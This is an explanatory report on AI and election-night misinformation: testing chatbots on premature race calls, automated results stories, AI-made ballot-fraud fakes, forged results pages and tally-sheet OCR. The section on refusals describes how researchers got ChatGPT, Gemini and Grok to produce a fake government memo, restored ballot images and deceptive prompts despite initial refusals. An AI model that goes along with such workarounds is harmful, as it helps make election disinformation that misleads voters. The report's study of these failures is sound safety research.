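Each round has 1,800 questions, so the 144 rounds in the first 24 hours would produce 259,200 answers, fewer than Innovating for the Public Good planned to collect. De la Fuente and colleagues paid an average of 1.7 to 17.5 cents per answer, depending on the model. At those prices, the first 24 hours would cost about $4,400 to $45,400.

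Sending questions directly to a model is cheap, but de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that it may bypass the election safeguards a company builds into its app. Researchers would need to test a smaller sample of the questions in the apps themselves. This matters most for ChatGPT, because the AP's vote counts are a feature of the app.

A single accuracy score would be misleading. Suppose the AP calls a race three hours after the test begins and the candidate who led throughout wins. A chatbot that always names the leader as the winner would be wrong in the first 18 rounds and right in the next 126, so it would score 87.5 percent despite declaring a winner too early in every round before the call. A chatbot that always refused to name a winner would score 12.5 percent, although it never misled anyone.

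Researchers should report at least four figures for each chatbot. The most important is how often it named a winner before anyone had called the race. The others are how often it failed to name a winner after a call, how old its vote totals were, and how often it answered about the wrong race or year. Researchers should also report close races separately, because combining them with safe races would hide most of the errors.

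A chatbot that gets a race wrong may repeat the mistake for hours, so 144 answers about one race are closer to one observation than to 144. If a chatbot never named a premature winner in 100 races, the data would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent of races. That figure assumes the races are independent, which would be untrue if a fault in a shared feed affected several of them.

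The AP's log is a good but imperfect standard. Another network may call a race before the AP, and a chatbot that attributes the call to that network has answered correctly. The AP can also be wrong, as it was in California in 2018. Scorers should therefore check every answer again after officials certify the results. They should keep the two scores separate, because a chatbot that repeated a mistaken AP call and cited the AP gave the answer a careful reporter would have given at the time.

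Researchers could run a laboratory version of the test on any day. They could give a chatbot an invented results page for the worked example, at a point where A still leads, and ask who won. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the headline, the time on the page, whether a forecast favours A, or whether the user insists that A has won. Because the race is invented, no model could have the outcome in its training data. The live test would show how often chatbots name a false winner, while the laboratory version would show which features of the page or the question cause the error.

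## Can automated news writing report a result that does not exist?

Newsrooms use software similar to chatbots, and an older kind, to write stories for the public. Either kind can report a result that does not exist, because it writes whatever its data and instructions lead to. No newsroom appears to have published an automatically written story that named a false election winner. In the closest cases, a television station broadcast test results by mistake, and one of Apple's AI summaries announced a sports champion before the final.

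### How a template writes a results story

In template writing, journalists write the sentences in advance and a program fills in the blanks. In the worked example, a newsroom's data feed might contain this row once officials had counted 700,000 ballots.

| Race | Votes for A | Votes for B | Expected vote counted | Winner called | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 378,000 | 322,000 | 70% | none | live |

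The program then does the following.

1. It calculates the shares, 54 and 46 percent, and the margin, 56,000 votes.
2. It compares the row with conditions that journalists have set. If the "Winner called" field contains a name, the program picks a sentence with "has won". If the field contains "none", it picks one with "leads".
3. It puts the names and figures into the sentence.
4. It publishes the story or sends it to an editor, and starts again when the row changes.

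The output would be "A leads B by 54 percent to 46, with 70 percent of the expected vote counted."

It is hard to foresee every kind of data a news template might receive. Ties, run-offs, withdrawn calls and empty fields each need a rule. Molumby (2020), in *Publishing semi-automated content at the BBC*, describes anticipating such cases as a new skill for journalists, who normally write about the one thing that happened. A careless rule can produce a false winner from accurate data. For example, a template might declare the leader the winner once all precincts have reported. In a state where that measure excludes postal ballots, it would declare a winner even if 300,000 ballots were still uncounted.

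### The record of Le Monde, the Washington Post and the BBC

For the French elections of 2015, the newspaper Le Monde and its partner Syllabs generated 150,000 web pages covering 36,000 municipalities, according to The Jakarta Post's *Robo journalism gains traction in shifting media landscape* (2019). Checking each page for one minute would have taken an editor 2,500 hours, so the pages' accuracy depended almost entirely on the data and the template.

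The Washington Post's system, Heliograf, covered nearly 500 American races in November 2016. It wrote short updates from the AP's data, which went automatically into the paper's live blog, according to *A snapshot of news organisations' reporting on US election day*. Reporters added their own analysis of House and Senate races, and the stories changed as results came in, Poynter reported. Neither Le Monde nor the Post appears to have published a record of errors.

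For the British general election of December 2019, the BBC's News Labs team wrote sentences for a party holding, losing or gaining a seat, and connected them to the BBC's results feed through a template. Journalists in four newsrooms received an alert for each new story, checked it, added local news and published it. By the next day they had published 649 stories in English and 40 in Welsh, with one of the 650 constituencies still to declare. The stories averaged about 145 words, and the journalists published more than one a minute for ten hours.

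BBC News Labs' *General election 2019* (2019) describes the drafts as accurate before editing, but this is the judgement of the team that built the system, and it gives no count of corrections. Molumby adds that editors came to trust the system as they read more of its stories. This trust speeds up the work, but an editor who has read 60 correct stories may check the next one less carefully.

The BBC also had an easier task than an American newsroom. British officials announce a constituency's result only when its count is complete, so the BBC's template never had to distinguish a lead from a win. Heliograf had to make that distinction, so the missing record of its errors matters more.

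According to *Computational Campaign Coverage*, a project that published nearly 22,000 automated articles about forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election, news-writing programs make fewer errors than any human journalist on routine subjects. This is probably true of copying and arithmetic, but a program given a false number will reliably copy it into the article.

### Test results on the air

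Newsrooms regularly put results that do not exist into their systems, because they have to test those systems before election night. The BBC ran old election data through its template to show senior editors how it would behave. American newsrooms receive invented results for the same purpose.

On 27 October 2024, nine days before the presidential election, the Pennsylvania television station WNEP showed some of these invented results for several minutes at the bottom of the screen during a Formula 1 race. With 100 percent of the vote supposedly counted, Kamala Harris had 3,293,712 votes and Donald Trump had 2,997,793, according to The Washington Times (2024). WNEP apologised and explained that the numbers were randomly generated to help newsrooms check their equipment.

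People on social media took the numbers as proof that someone had rigged the election. One user asked how the station could know "the EXACT number of votes", in a post quoted in *An ABC News affiliate in Pennsylvania accidentally aired test election results* (O'Rourke, 2024). ABC15 reported that Elon Musk, the owner of X, called the broadcast a Freudian slip. Trump then won Pennsylvania, although the supposed plan was to give the state to Harris.

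O'Rourke lists two earlier accidents of this kind. In 2020 a Detroit station showed Trump winning Michigan by 50 percent to 44 during an episode of The Bachelorette, but Biden won the state. In 2022 a Phoenix station showed Katie Hobbs winning the race for governor of Arizona with 53 percent. Hobbs won with 50.33 percent, which made the error easier to present as evidence of a conspiracy than the Detroit test.

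None of these accidents involved AI or automated writing, but a template connected to the same data could have produced a story headed "Harris wins Pennsylvania". Checking the arithmetic would not have stopped it, because invented totals can add up correctly. In the example row, the "Type of data" field should contain "test", and the program should refuse to publish any row with that label. A second rule should reject any result that arrives before the polls close, in case someone forgets the label.

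### How a language model writes the same story

A language model can receive the same row as text, with an instruction to write two paragraphs about it. It will usually get the figures right, because it can copy them from the row. But no rule makes its use of "wins" depend on the "Winner called" field, and it can add claims about things the row has no field for.

| Problem | What a template writes | What a language model may write |
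|---|---|---|
| The row contains test data | A report of the invented result | The same report, perhaps with reasons for the victory |
| Someone types 738,000 votes for A instead of 378,000 | "A leads by 416,000 votes" | The same, perhaps with a comment on A's landslide |
| The "Winner called" field is missing | An error message or the wrong sentence, depending on the rules | "A has won", inferred from the lead |
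| A's lead has fallen from 96,000 to 56,000 | "A's lead has fallen by 40,000" | A cause, such as "after officials found more ballots" |
| The row is correct and complete | "A leads" | Usually "A leads", occasionally "A wins" |

Simple data checks would catch the typing error, because it gives A and B a combined 1,060,000 votes when only a million are expected. The invented cause is harder to catch and could do more harm. A's lead fell because officials had started counting postal ballots, but the row does not include that information. If the article attributed the drop to newly found ballots, the newsroom would be repeating the fraud claims of 2020 about an ordinary late shift in the count.

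The two techniques also need different kinds of checking. If a template has the wrong rule for uncalled races, every story about such a race contains the same mistake. An editor who reads one will find it and can correct them all by changing the rule. But if a language model writes 500 stories and turns "leads" into "wins" in five of them, an editor who reads 50 at random has a 59 percent chance of missing all five.

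A short program could hold back any story that contains "won", "wins" or "elected" when the "Winner called" field is empty, and any story with a figure that is not in the data. It would sometimes hold back a correct story, such as one that mentions who won four years earlier, and an editor could then release it. The program could not check whether an explanation was true, so it is safest to leave explanations to reporters.

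### Apple's summaries

Language models also write from other people's articles, and may then have no row of results data to follow. One example is Apple's notification summaries, which condensed several alerts from a news app into a line or two on an iPhone's lock screen. In December 2024 one falsely reported, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. In January 2025 another announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had won only his semi-final.

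Littler won the final the next day, so the summary resembles a premature race call that later proves correct. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps that month. Apple restored them later in 2025 as an option, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

The best-known errors did not concern elections, but an alert about a partial count could easily be distorted in the same way when shortened. The BBC could correct its own alerts, but it could not check the summaries before they appeared beside its logo.

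### Newsroom practice in 2025 and 2026

Bay City News, which covers 13 counties around San Francisco, has published a candid account of using AI on live results. According to Local News Matters' *A playbook for newsrooms revolutionizing election coverage with AI Part II* (2026), the AP and other large services do not supply most local results, so Bay City News staff used to copy the figures for dozens of city, county and school board races by hand.

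One newsroom's first attempt to report results automatically, in November 2024, failed on election night. Rowlands and Zavala (2025), in *Election night mayhem with an AI twist*, explain that the programs they wrote with AI help kept breaking because each county laid out its results differently. Some counties listed candidates in order of votes, so names as well as numbers moved when the lead changed. Two counties had not released a sample page by the time polls closed. The newsroom gave readers links to the official county pages instead, and used its own display only for the certified results in December.

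A program that stops working does little damage. But if a results page listed the leader first, a program that assumed the first number always belonged to candidate A would give A's votes to candidate B as soon as B took the lead. A similar error occurred in Antrim County in 2020, when a computer matched votes to the wrong positions in a list.

For the November 2025 election, the Bay City News team planned to take screenshots of county pages and have ChatGPT convert them into a table. In tests the models were inconsistent, and the team feared they would invent data. The night before the election, it stopped using AI to read results. It used Claude and ChatGPT to help write ordinary programs that collected the numbers, and these worked for about half a dozen counties. By June 2026, the team could publish results on its website with one click after a person had checked them, according to Reynolds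 Journalism Institute's *Bay City News Election Playbook, Part 2*.

This arrangement keeps the language model away from the live figures. An ordinary program gives the same output every time it reads the same page, and its programmers can find and correct a faulty line. The evidence for the arrangement is the newsroom's own account of two small elections, which gives no error count. The case against letting models read the numbers may soon be out of date, since it comes from a test in late 2025, and the newsroom's publisher advises colleagues to retry failed methods after a month.

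Larger organisations have said less about results stories. The AP's listed AI projects include English-to-Spanish translation, checked by a person, and trials of suggested headlines and story summaries. It does not appear to have said whether it used any of these on results in 2025 or 2026. Each could misreport a lead as a win. For example, the Spanish word *gana* can mean either "wins" or "is winning", so a headline that uses it needs an editor who knows whether anyone has called the race.

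CJR (2026) reported that in January 2026 Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, hired a specialist to turn reporters' material into ordinary news articles with an in-house version of ChatGPT and to check the facts. One person can check a story against the reporter's notes, but it would be much harder to check hundreds of election results that change every few minutes.

Labels are a weaker safeguard. The Current (2024), a newsroom in Georgia, marked its AP-supplied results page "Automatically Generated", but the standard explanation beneath the label had a blank where the source's name belonged. The page credited the AP elsewhere, so the mistake was harmless, but it is typical of templates, which print unfilled blanks unless they are programmed not to.

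### Websites that rewrite or copy newsroom pages

Some websites publish newsroom material without a newsroom's checks. In March 2026, Political Bytes, which describes itself as an "AI-Powered Newsroom", rewrote an AP explainer about race calls. Its articles have one section for what the right is saying and another for what the left is saying. The AP explainer was about counting, so *AP Explains Process for Calling Election Races Across Country* (2026) put Republicans' preference for voting in person in the first section and Democrats' preference for voting by post in the second. Both facts are accurate, but neither is a statement by a party. On election night, a fixed format like this could similarly require a winner for every race, even undecided ones.

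NBC News Clone carries *NBC News Decision Desk*, an explainer from an earlier midterm election, under a notice that the site has rewritten the article. The explainer still lists the National Election Pool as NBC's source of vote counts, an arrangement that ended before the 2026 midterms. It also distinguishes a "projected winner", an "apparent winner" and a "winner", according to how certain NBC is. A rewrite that replaced all three terms with "winner" would remove the warning that a recount might still change the result.

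Another site, whose address does not belong to the AP, carries copies of AP pages. Its copy of *North Dakota primary results*, the page for the state's June 2026 primary, includes the credits for Recht, Sweedler and Yoon and the AP's appeal for donations. A copied results page can go out of date while still looking like the AP's work.

None of these pages reports a false result, and the text of the copied North Dakota page contains no vote figures. But a chatbot could retrieve one of them on election night and cite the AP or NBC for its contents.

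### Seven reporters who did not exist

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had shut down an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) dates the first article to July 2025 and the last to October 2026. One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, was presented as an American freelance writer, but his Instagram account was based in Iran.

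*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, write pitches to editors and draft reports on their own work. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. The articles had a better chance of reaching readers because one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the number of people who read them is unknown.

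*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) calls the operation's articles "fabricated news stories" and treats them as a warning for the election. The articles' supposed authors were certainly fabricated. The articles were mainly about the war between the United States and Iran and, to a lesser degree, American politics, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes the Hoskins article that ran in a small Florida newspaper as an opinion column. No account of the operation mentions an election result.

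The outlets' checks varied. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors on Middle East Monitor, a British site that later removed their author pages. Hoskins's posts on the American site Daily Kos appeared in a section where anyone can publish without staff review, so they are weak evidence that AI deceived an editor.

An invented freelancer would struggle to place a false race call, because an editor can check it against the AP's in seconds. A column explaining why a lead disappeared overnight would work better, because editors have no feed for checking opinions. Such a column could use accurate vote totals and still blame an ordinary late shift in the count on fraud.

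## What can fake images, recordings and results pages do while votes are counted?

Anyone can post a fake photograph directly to social media, whereas a false news story needs a website or an editor to publish it. AI tools can now make convincing fakes of ballot fraud in minutes, but there are few documented cases of people spreading them while officials were still counting votes.

### What the generators will make

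The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven co-authors, who described how it worked:

1. The researchers chose false claims that recur in American elections, such as rigged machines and ballots "dumped" after the polls close. They asked the main chatbots how to make material about these claims as convincing as possible, and all of them helped.
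2. They asked the chatbots to write 100 prompts that would work in any image or video tool. Most refused because the material would be deceptive. xAI's Grok wrote the prompts. It warned that some could lead to civil unrest but noted that its rules did not disallow election disinformation. In later runs it left out that remark and still wrote the prompts.
3. They entered the prompts into image, video and audio generators. Every tool produced some deceptive material.
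4. They gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic.

The results included a person pushing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, according to Ahmed, who worked on the study. The tools often added convincing details that nobody had requested, such as government seals and the likenesses of real officials. A couple of years earlier, garbled text might have exposed a fake, but Norden found the lettering "super convincing".

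Norden says each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive files, which is too vague to compare the companies. Other tests give rates, but they used different tools and prompts.

| Test | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), 2024 | Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio, Microsoft's Image Creator | Election disinformation in 41% of 160 runs |
| TIME, 2025 | Google's Veo 3 | Realistic clips, one of an election worker shredding ballots |
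| NewsGuard, 2025 | OpenAI's Sora 2 | False or misleading news videos in 80% of tests |
| Brennan Center, spring 2026 | Six image generators | Fake election material from all six |
| Brennan Center, October 2026 | The same six | One company clearly safer, two tools worse, the others little changed |

One of the 40 prompts in CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* asked for boxes of ballots in a dumpster. Others asked for a candidate in hospital or in jail, so the 41 percent is not a rate for fake counting scenes. TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) describes what journalists made but gives no success rate. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reports in *OpenAI's Sora* that the app took only minutes to produce its videos, including one that showed an election official in Moldova destroying pro-Russian ballots.

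### Refusals that a user can undo

Some of the refusals in the Brennan Center's study gave little protection. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a memo from the Department of Homeland Security about a cover-up of fraud in 2024. The slower version of the chatbot, which reasons before it answers, refused but offered to make a memo from the "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fictional. The researchers accepted, then asked the faster version to remove the mark and restore the real department's name, which it did at once.

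One company's refusal to help with a fake matters less if its competitors' tools will do the part it refused. Runway, an image and video tool, made a scene of someone tampering with post but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. When the researchers uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, it did. A forger can also get prompts from Grok and use them in a generator whose own chatbot would have refused to write them.

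By October, OpenAI's two versions no longer differed in whether they would make a realistic memo. The faster one drew it as a cartoon and the slower one refused. Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting postal voting, which it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), Gemini made more realistic images than in the spring. They no longer had a visible watermark, but they still had an invisible one.

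Ahmed and Doyle (2026) published the retest as *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. The title overstates the results, since only two of the six tools had become more willing. The results support the narrower conclusion that someone who wanted a fake picture of ballot fraud on 3 November 2026 could have made one with a mainstream product. They do not show how many people tried.

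### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

In the text-only part of the Brennan Center's study, researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots. The chatbots disputed every claim, even when pressed, but half of all their responses contained a factual error or a bad citation. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Many of the broken links in the responses led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

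Norden describes the same chatbots as uniformly bad at recognising AI-made images, including ones they had generated themselves. They matched fake scenes to real events and credited invented photographs to real people.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, a NewsGuard study, measured a similar failure with video. They used Sora to make 20 videos about claims that NewsGuard had already found false, and removed the Sora watermark from a copy of each with a free tool. They uploaded both versions to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

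The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that half the clips a user sees are fake, that the chatbot always recognises a genuine clip, and that it answers "real" whenever it fails to identify a fake.

| Chatbot | Failed without watermark | Failed with watermark | Chance that an unwatermarked clip is fake after the chatbot calls it real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 49% |
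| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 48% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 44% |

The user would have put the chance at 50 percent before asking, so Grok's answer adds almost no information. The calculation slightly understates the chatbots' reliability, because Chomnalez and Marchl also counted refusals to answer as failures, and a refusal does not tell the user that the clip is real. But it also overstates their reliability by assuming that chatbots never cast doubt on genuine material. *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test in which researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten real news photographs and asked them to confirm that each was real and identify details such as its place and date. RNZ (2025) reported that all seven failed to identify the photographs' origins correctly.

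Chatbots rarely warn users about this weakness. In the NewsGuard test, ChatGPT disclosed that it could not detect AI-made content in 2.5 percent of cases, Gemini in 10 percent and Grok in 13 percent. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot do this. Grok attributed one watermarked clip to "Sora News", which does not exist.

Detection improves when a chatbot reads a mark that the generator left in the file instead of judging the picture by its appearance. Gemini recognised all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's generator, even after the visible watermark was removed. Norden says Gemini was the only chatbot the Brennan Center found using such marks after 2 August 2026, when a California law began requiring them in AI-made images. Gemini's answers also became less confident and referred users to other sources. Two months later, most chatbots were still not checking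 for the required labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

Fact-checkers had already refuted the claims in NewsGuard's videos, but a new clip posted during a count would have no refutation online yet. A user who asks in words whether officials dumped ballots overnight will probably get a sound answer, but one who uploads a fake picture of this may be told that the picture is authentic.

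### What has circulated, and when

Most of the well-known cases happened before the vote. Those fakes could influence voters or prepare people to distrust the result, but they could not misrepresent the count because counting had not begun. The table covers six cases from 2023 to June 2026.

| Case | What the fake claimed | Timing | Made with AI? | First rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2023 | A party leader was planning to rig the vote | Two days before voting | Probably | The two people imitated, quickly |
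| Pakistan, 2024 | Imran Khan's party had won | During the count | Yes, with a label | None needed for the voice, since the party disclosed it |
| Bucks County, Pennsylvania, 2024 | An election worker was destroying Trump votes | 12 days before election day | No, people staged it | The county, the same day |
| Moldova, 2025 | 42% of absentee ballots were fraudulent | About six months after the vote | Unclear | NewsGuard, later |
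| Ireland, 2025 | A candidate for president had withdrawn | Days before voting | Yes | The candidate, within hours |
| California, 2026 | A voter was stuffing a ballot box | During the count | Yes | PolitiFact, three days later |

#### A claim of victory

Pakistan's authorities suspended mobile phone service on polling day, 8 February 2024, and the results came in very slowly. The next day the former prime minister Nawaz Sharif claimed victory for his party. Imran Khan, another former prime minister, was in prison, and his party answered with a video in which an AI copy of his voice claimed victory for his side. The video carried a notice that the voice was artificial.

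Khan's own party made this premature victory claim in his name and disclosed that it had used AI, so it was not a deepfake meant to deceive. When the election commission finished publishing results on 11 February, candidates backed by Khan's party had won more than 90 seats and Sharif's party 75, and neither had a majority. AI let Khan, who was in prison, join a dispute over the count that would have taken place anyway. Someone else could use the same technique, without disclosing it, to make a candidate appear to claim victory or concede.

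#### A plot to rig the vote

The best-known fake recording about election rigging comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both denied that the conversation took place, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovak media could not report on the clip freely because it appeared during the quiet period before the vote. The Federalist's *How AI Chatbots Are Already Interfering in Elections* (2024), citing AP reporting, describes another clip in which Šimečka seemed to plan to raise the price of beer.

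Progressive Slovakia finished second, about five points behind the winner. No one has established how many voters heard the recording or whether it changed any votes. The recording wasn't about the count, but one like it could have been used as "proof" of fraud if the result had been close.

In Moldova, a false claim about the vote spread months after officials had declared the result. In late May 2025, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging service Telegram shared a video with the BBC's logo, which claimed that people using dead voters' identities had cast 42 percent of the absentee ballots in the November 2024 presidential election. NewsGuard calls this one of the most viral false stories about President Maia Sandu's government. The claim attacked Sandu's legitimacy, and a forger could use the same method, a false statistic under a trusted logo, on election night.

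#### A false news bulletin

Days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a video on Facebook imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. It showed a deepfake of the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, followed by imitations of RTÉ journalists reporting that the vote would not go ahead and that her opponent had won automatically. Connolly denounced the video, and Meta removed it within hours. She won the election easily.

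The Irish case is the closest of these to a false race call, because it used a newsreader's likeness to announce a winner. Connolly could easily refute it by saying that she was still a candidate. A fake AP or network race call during a count would be harder to refute if no real call had been made, because the network could deny making the call but could not yet say who had won.

#### Destroyed ballots

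On 24 October 2024, a video spread online that seemed to show an election worker in Bucks County opening postal ballots and tearing up those marked for Donald Trump. The county's election board said the same day that the video was fake, partly because the envelopes did not match the real ones. The next day, federal agencies attributed it to Russia. Kiowa County Press' *Experts express caution over post-election AI deepfakes* reports that the county asked Pennsylvania's attorney general to look into the case.

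The video was made without AI, using a person, some paper and a camera. It was convincing enough to spread widely, but investigators could check the props. An AI-made clip would also need to show correct envelopes, but the Brennan Center found that generators now add realistic seals and text, which suggests that mistakes in these details will become less common.

The clearest example of a deceptive AI fake during a count comes from California. Voting in the state's primary ended on 2 June 2026, and officials kept counting for weeks, as usual. Trump amplified claims that the primary was rigged. On 5 June people posted an image of a blue-haired "California voter" pushing ballots into a box. In *Image of a blue-haired person does not show 'California voter' committing fraud*, Tuquero (2026) found a watermark from a Google AI tool and rated the claim false on 8 June.

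The lettering on the box in the picture was warped and misspelt. PolitiFact found the picture posted on X, TikTok, Facebook and Threads. California lets voters choose someone else to return their ballots, so even a genuine photograph of a person posting several ballots would not prove a crime. The image illustrated a fraud story that was already circulating, much as real but misdescribed photographs had done in 2020. Even this crude fake went three days without a published correction. The number of people who saw it is unknown.

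### Election day, 3 November 2026

A real fault caused the most prominent rumour AP's fact-checkers examined on the day of the midterms. When the polls opened in Westchester County, New York, a programming error stopped scanners from accepting paper ballots. Poll workers told voters to put their ballots in bags for scanning later. A judge let officials move thousands of ballots to a secure warehouse. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) reported that counting would be delayed until at least Wednesday.

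The county contained a contested House seat, so the fault slowed the count and made the delay look suspicious. Posts accused Democrats of stopping Republicans from voting on election day, and one urged readers to "flood the zone with our own people". Mike Lawler, the Republican defending the seat, told a news conference that there were "no shenanigans going on here". His denial was useful evidence because the alleged plot would have harmed him. The fact check appeared the same day, much faster than the correction in California.

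Some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, reported getting text messages, not sent by the county, about changes to polling places. Election watchdogs did not know who had sent them or whether the sender meant to deceive. AP's *US Midterm Polls* (2026), an update published the next day, still listed both incidents first.

AP did not attribute either incident to AI. The scanner fault was real, the accusations AP quoted were a sentence or two long, and anyone can write a false text message. A language model could have written thousands of variations on the texts, but no published evidence shows that one did. In Westchester, as in 2020, people took a real problem and gave it a false motive. The story spread without a fake image, though one might have added to it.

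### False results pages

A forger who wants to show the wrong winner has three main options. The easiest is to fake a screenshot. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in an ordinary browser, without changing the real page, and take a picture of it. In the worked example, A leads by 56,000 votes with 700,000 ballots counted, so the forger could leave every vote total unchanged and just add a winner's tick next to A's name, or change "70 percent" counted to "98 percent".

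Someone can also build a look-alike site, which copies an election office's design and uses a similar address. In September 2020 the FBI and CISA warned that foreign actors might create or change websites to spread false information while officials were still counting. Generative AI makes the copying easier, since a language model can write the code for a page that resembles a county's. The address is still the best clue to whether a site is real. Only government bodies can register an address ending in .gov, but many county offices use other endings, so a different ending doesn't prove that a site is fake.

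No public report appears to describe a look-alike results page that misled many people during a count between 2023 and 2026. The copied AP and NBC pages described earlier show how easily such a page can be made, even if the copies' owners did not intend to deceive anyone about a result.

The third option is to break into the real site. The clearest example is Ukraine's presidential election on 25 May 2014, when hackers planted a graphic on the election commission's system that showed the far-right candidate Dmytro Yarosh winning with 37 percent. Officials removed it, but Russia's state-controlled Channel One broadcast the same false figures that evening. Petro Poroshenko had won with nearly 55 percent, and Yarosh received less than 1 percent.

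The hackers did not change any votes. Ukrainians had voted on paper, and the ballots were still in the polling stations. But a television audience had seen a false result that appeared to come from an official source. A less ambitious attack can take the real results page offline. In May 2018 the results site of Knox County, Tennessee, went down for about an hour as the polls closed in a primary. Staff handed out printed results instead, and the attack did not affect the vote totals.

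| What the attacker changes | What viewers see | What would still show the true result |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot | A false picture on social media | The official page, news sites and every later record |
| A look-alike site | A false page at a similar address | The official page and every later record |
| The official results site | A false or missing official page | The county's own totals, the AP's count, the printouts and the ballots |
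| The county's totals | A false result from the county itself | The precinct printouts and the paper ballots |
| The ballots | A false count | The number of ballots issued, and checks on their storage |

Each row requires more access than the one above it, and generative AI helps most with the first two. Language models can also help people find weaknesses in websites, so the third row is a growing concern. The AP gathers totals from reporters in county offices as well as from websites, which gives some protection against this.

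After a break-in, officials may find it hard to explain on election night that hackers reached an election system but the result is safe. Both can be true, but a forger could use the real break-in to make a fake memo or recording about the result more convincing.

### How many cases are there?

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) give the most sceptical count in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, collected by the magazine WIRED, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to make ordinary campaign material. For the deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a photograph, and found it modest. They concluded that political misinformation depends mainly on people's demand for it, and that cheaper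 production changes little.

Other reviews of 2024 reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive of AI use in the US election that showed no widespread use to deceive voters. The archive did include smaller cases, such as a deepfake in an attack advertisement and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* found that AI had not driven two of the largest false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the federal response to disasters. The best-known AI fake of that year was a January robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. It took a street magician 20 minutes and one dollar to make, but no similar call followed.

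These reviews may undercount fakes because they include only those that someone noticed, and most chatbots that people might ask cannot recognise a fake. The Brookings archive also relied on what people chose to submit. All three reviews cover 2024, before Veo 3 and Sora 2 made realistic video with sound easy to produce.

NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the 2026 midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October, EconoTimes reported. Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud, and X accounted for 57 percent of the appearances. NewsGuard did not establish that all of the claims used AI, so the total is not a count of deepfakes. The tally also ended eight days before vote counting began.

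Greene and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Many of those users may have wanted a joke or a harmless portrait, and one person could account for several refusals. The count also doesn't show whether users went on to another tool after being refused.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about cost is strongest for fakes prepared in advance. The makers of the Bucks County video had as long as they liked to prepare their props. During a count, a forger does not know which county will matter until the margin narrows, and may have only hours before officials finish. Hiring an actor and copying that county's envelopes would take too long, but AI can generate a fake in a few minutes. AI may therefore matter more during the count than during the campaign, even if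 the total number of deepfakes stays small.

No documented case up to the midterms involves a convincing AI fake about a particular county, made in response to a late shift in the count there. The California image appeared during a count, but it showed an unnamed voter at a generic ballot box and could have been made weeks earlier. The most direct way to find such a case would be to systematically search posts from 3 to 6 November 2026 about the counties that were still counting.

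## What happens when AI reads the tally sheets?

An official results site can show false totals even when nobody has tampered with them. In February 2024 Indonesia's election commission, the KPU, published thousands of wrong figures because an app called Sirekap had misread handwritten tally sheets. The errors did not decide the election, but the losing candidates made them a central issue in court.

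### Marks, digits and whole pages

Most ballot scanners measure how dark the paper is at fixed positions, such as the oval beside each name, rather than reading writing. They record a vote where the mark is dark enough. They can miss a faint mark, but at each position they can only record a vote or no vote.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of writing into text. *Transcription and Recognition of Italian Parliamentary Speeches Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) outlines the traditional method, in which software cleans up the image, works out the layout, separates the writing into single characters and identifies each one. On a tally sheet, the software has to choose among ten digits for each character.

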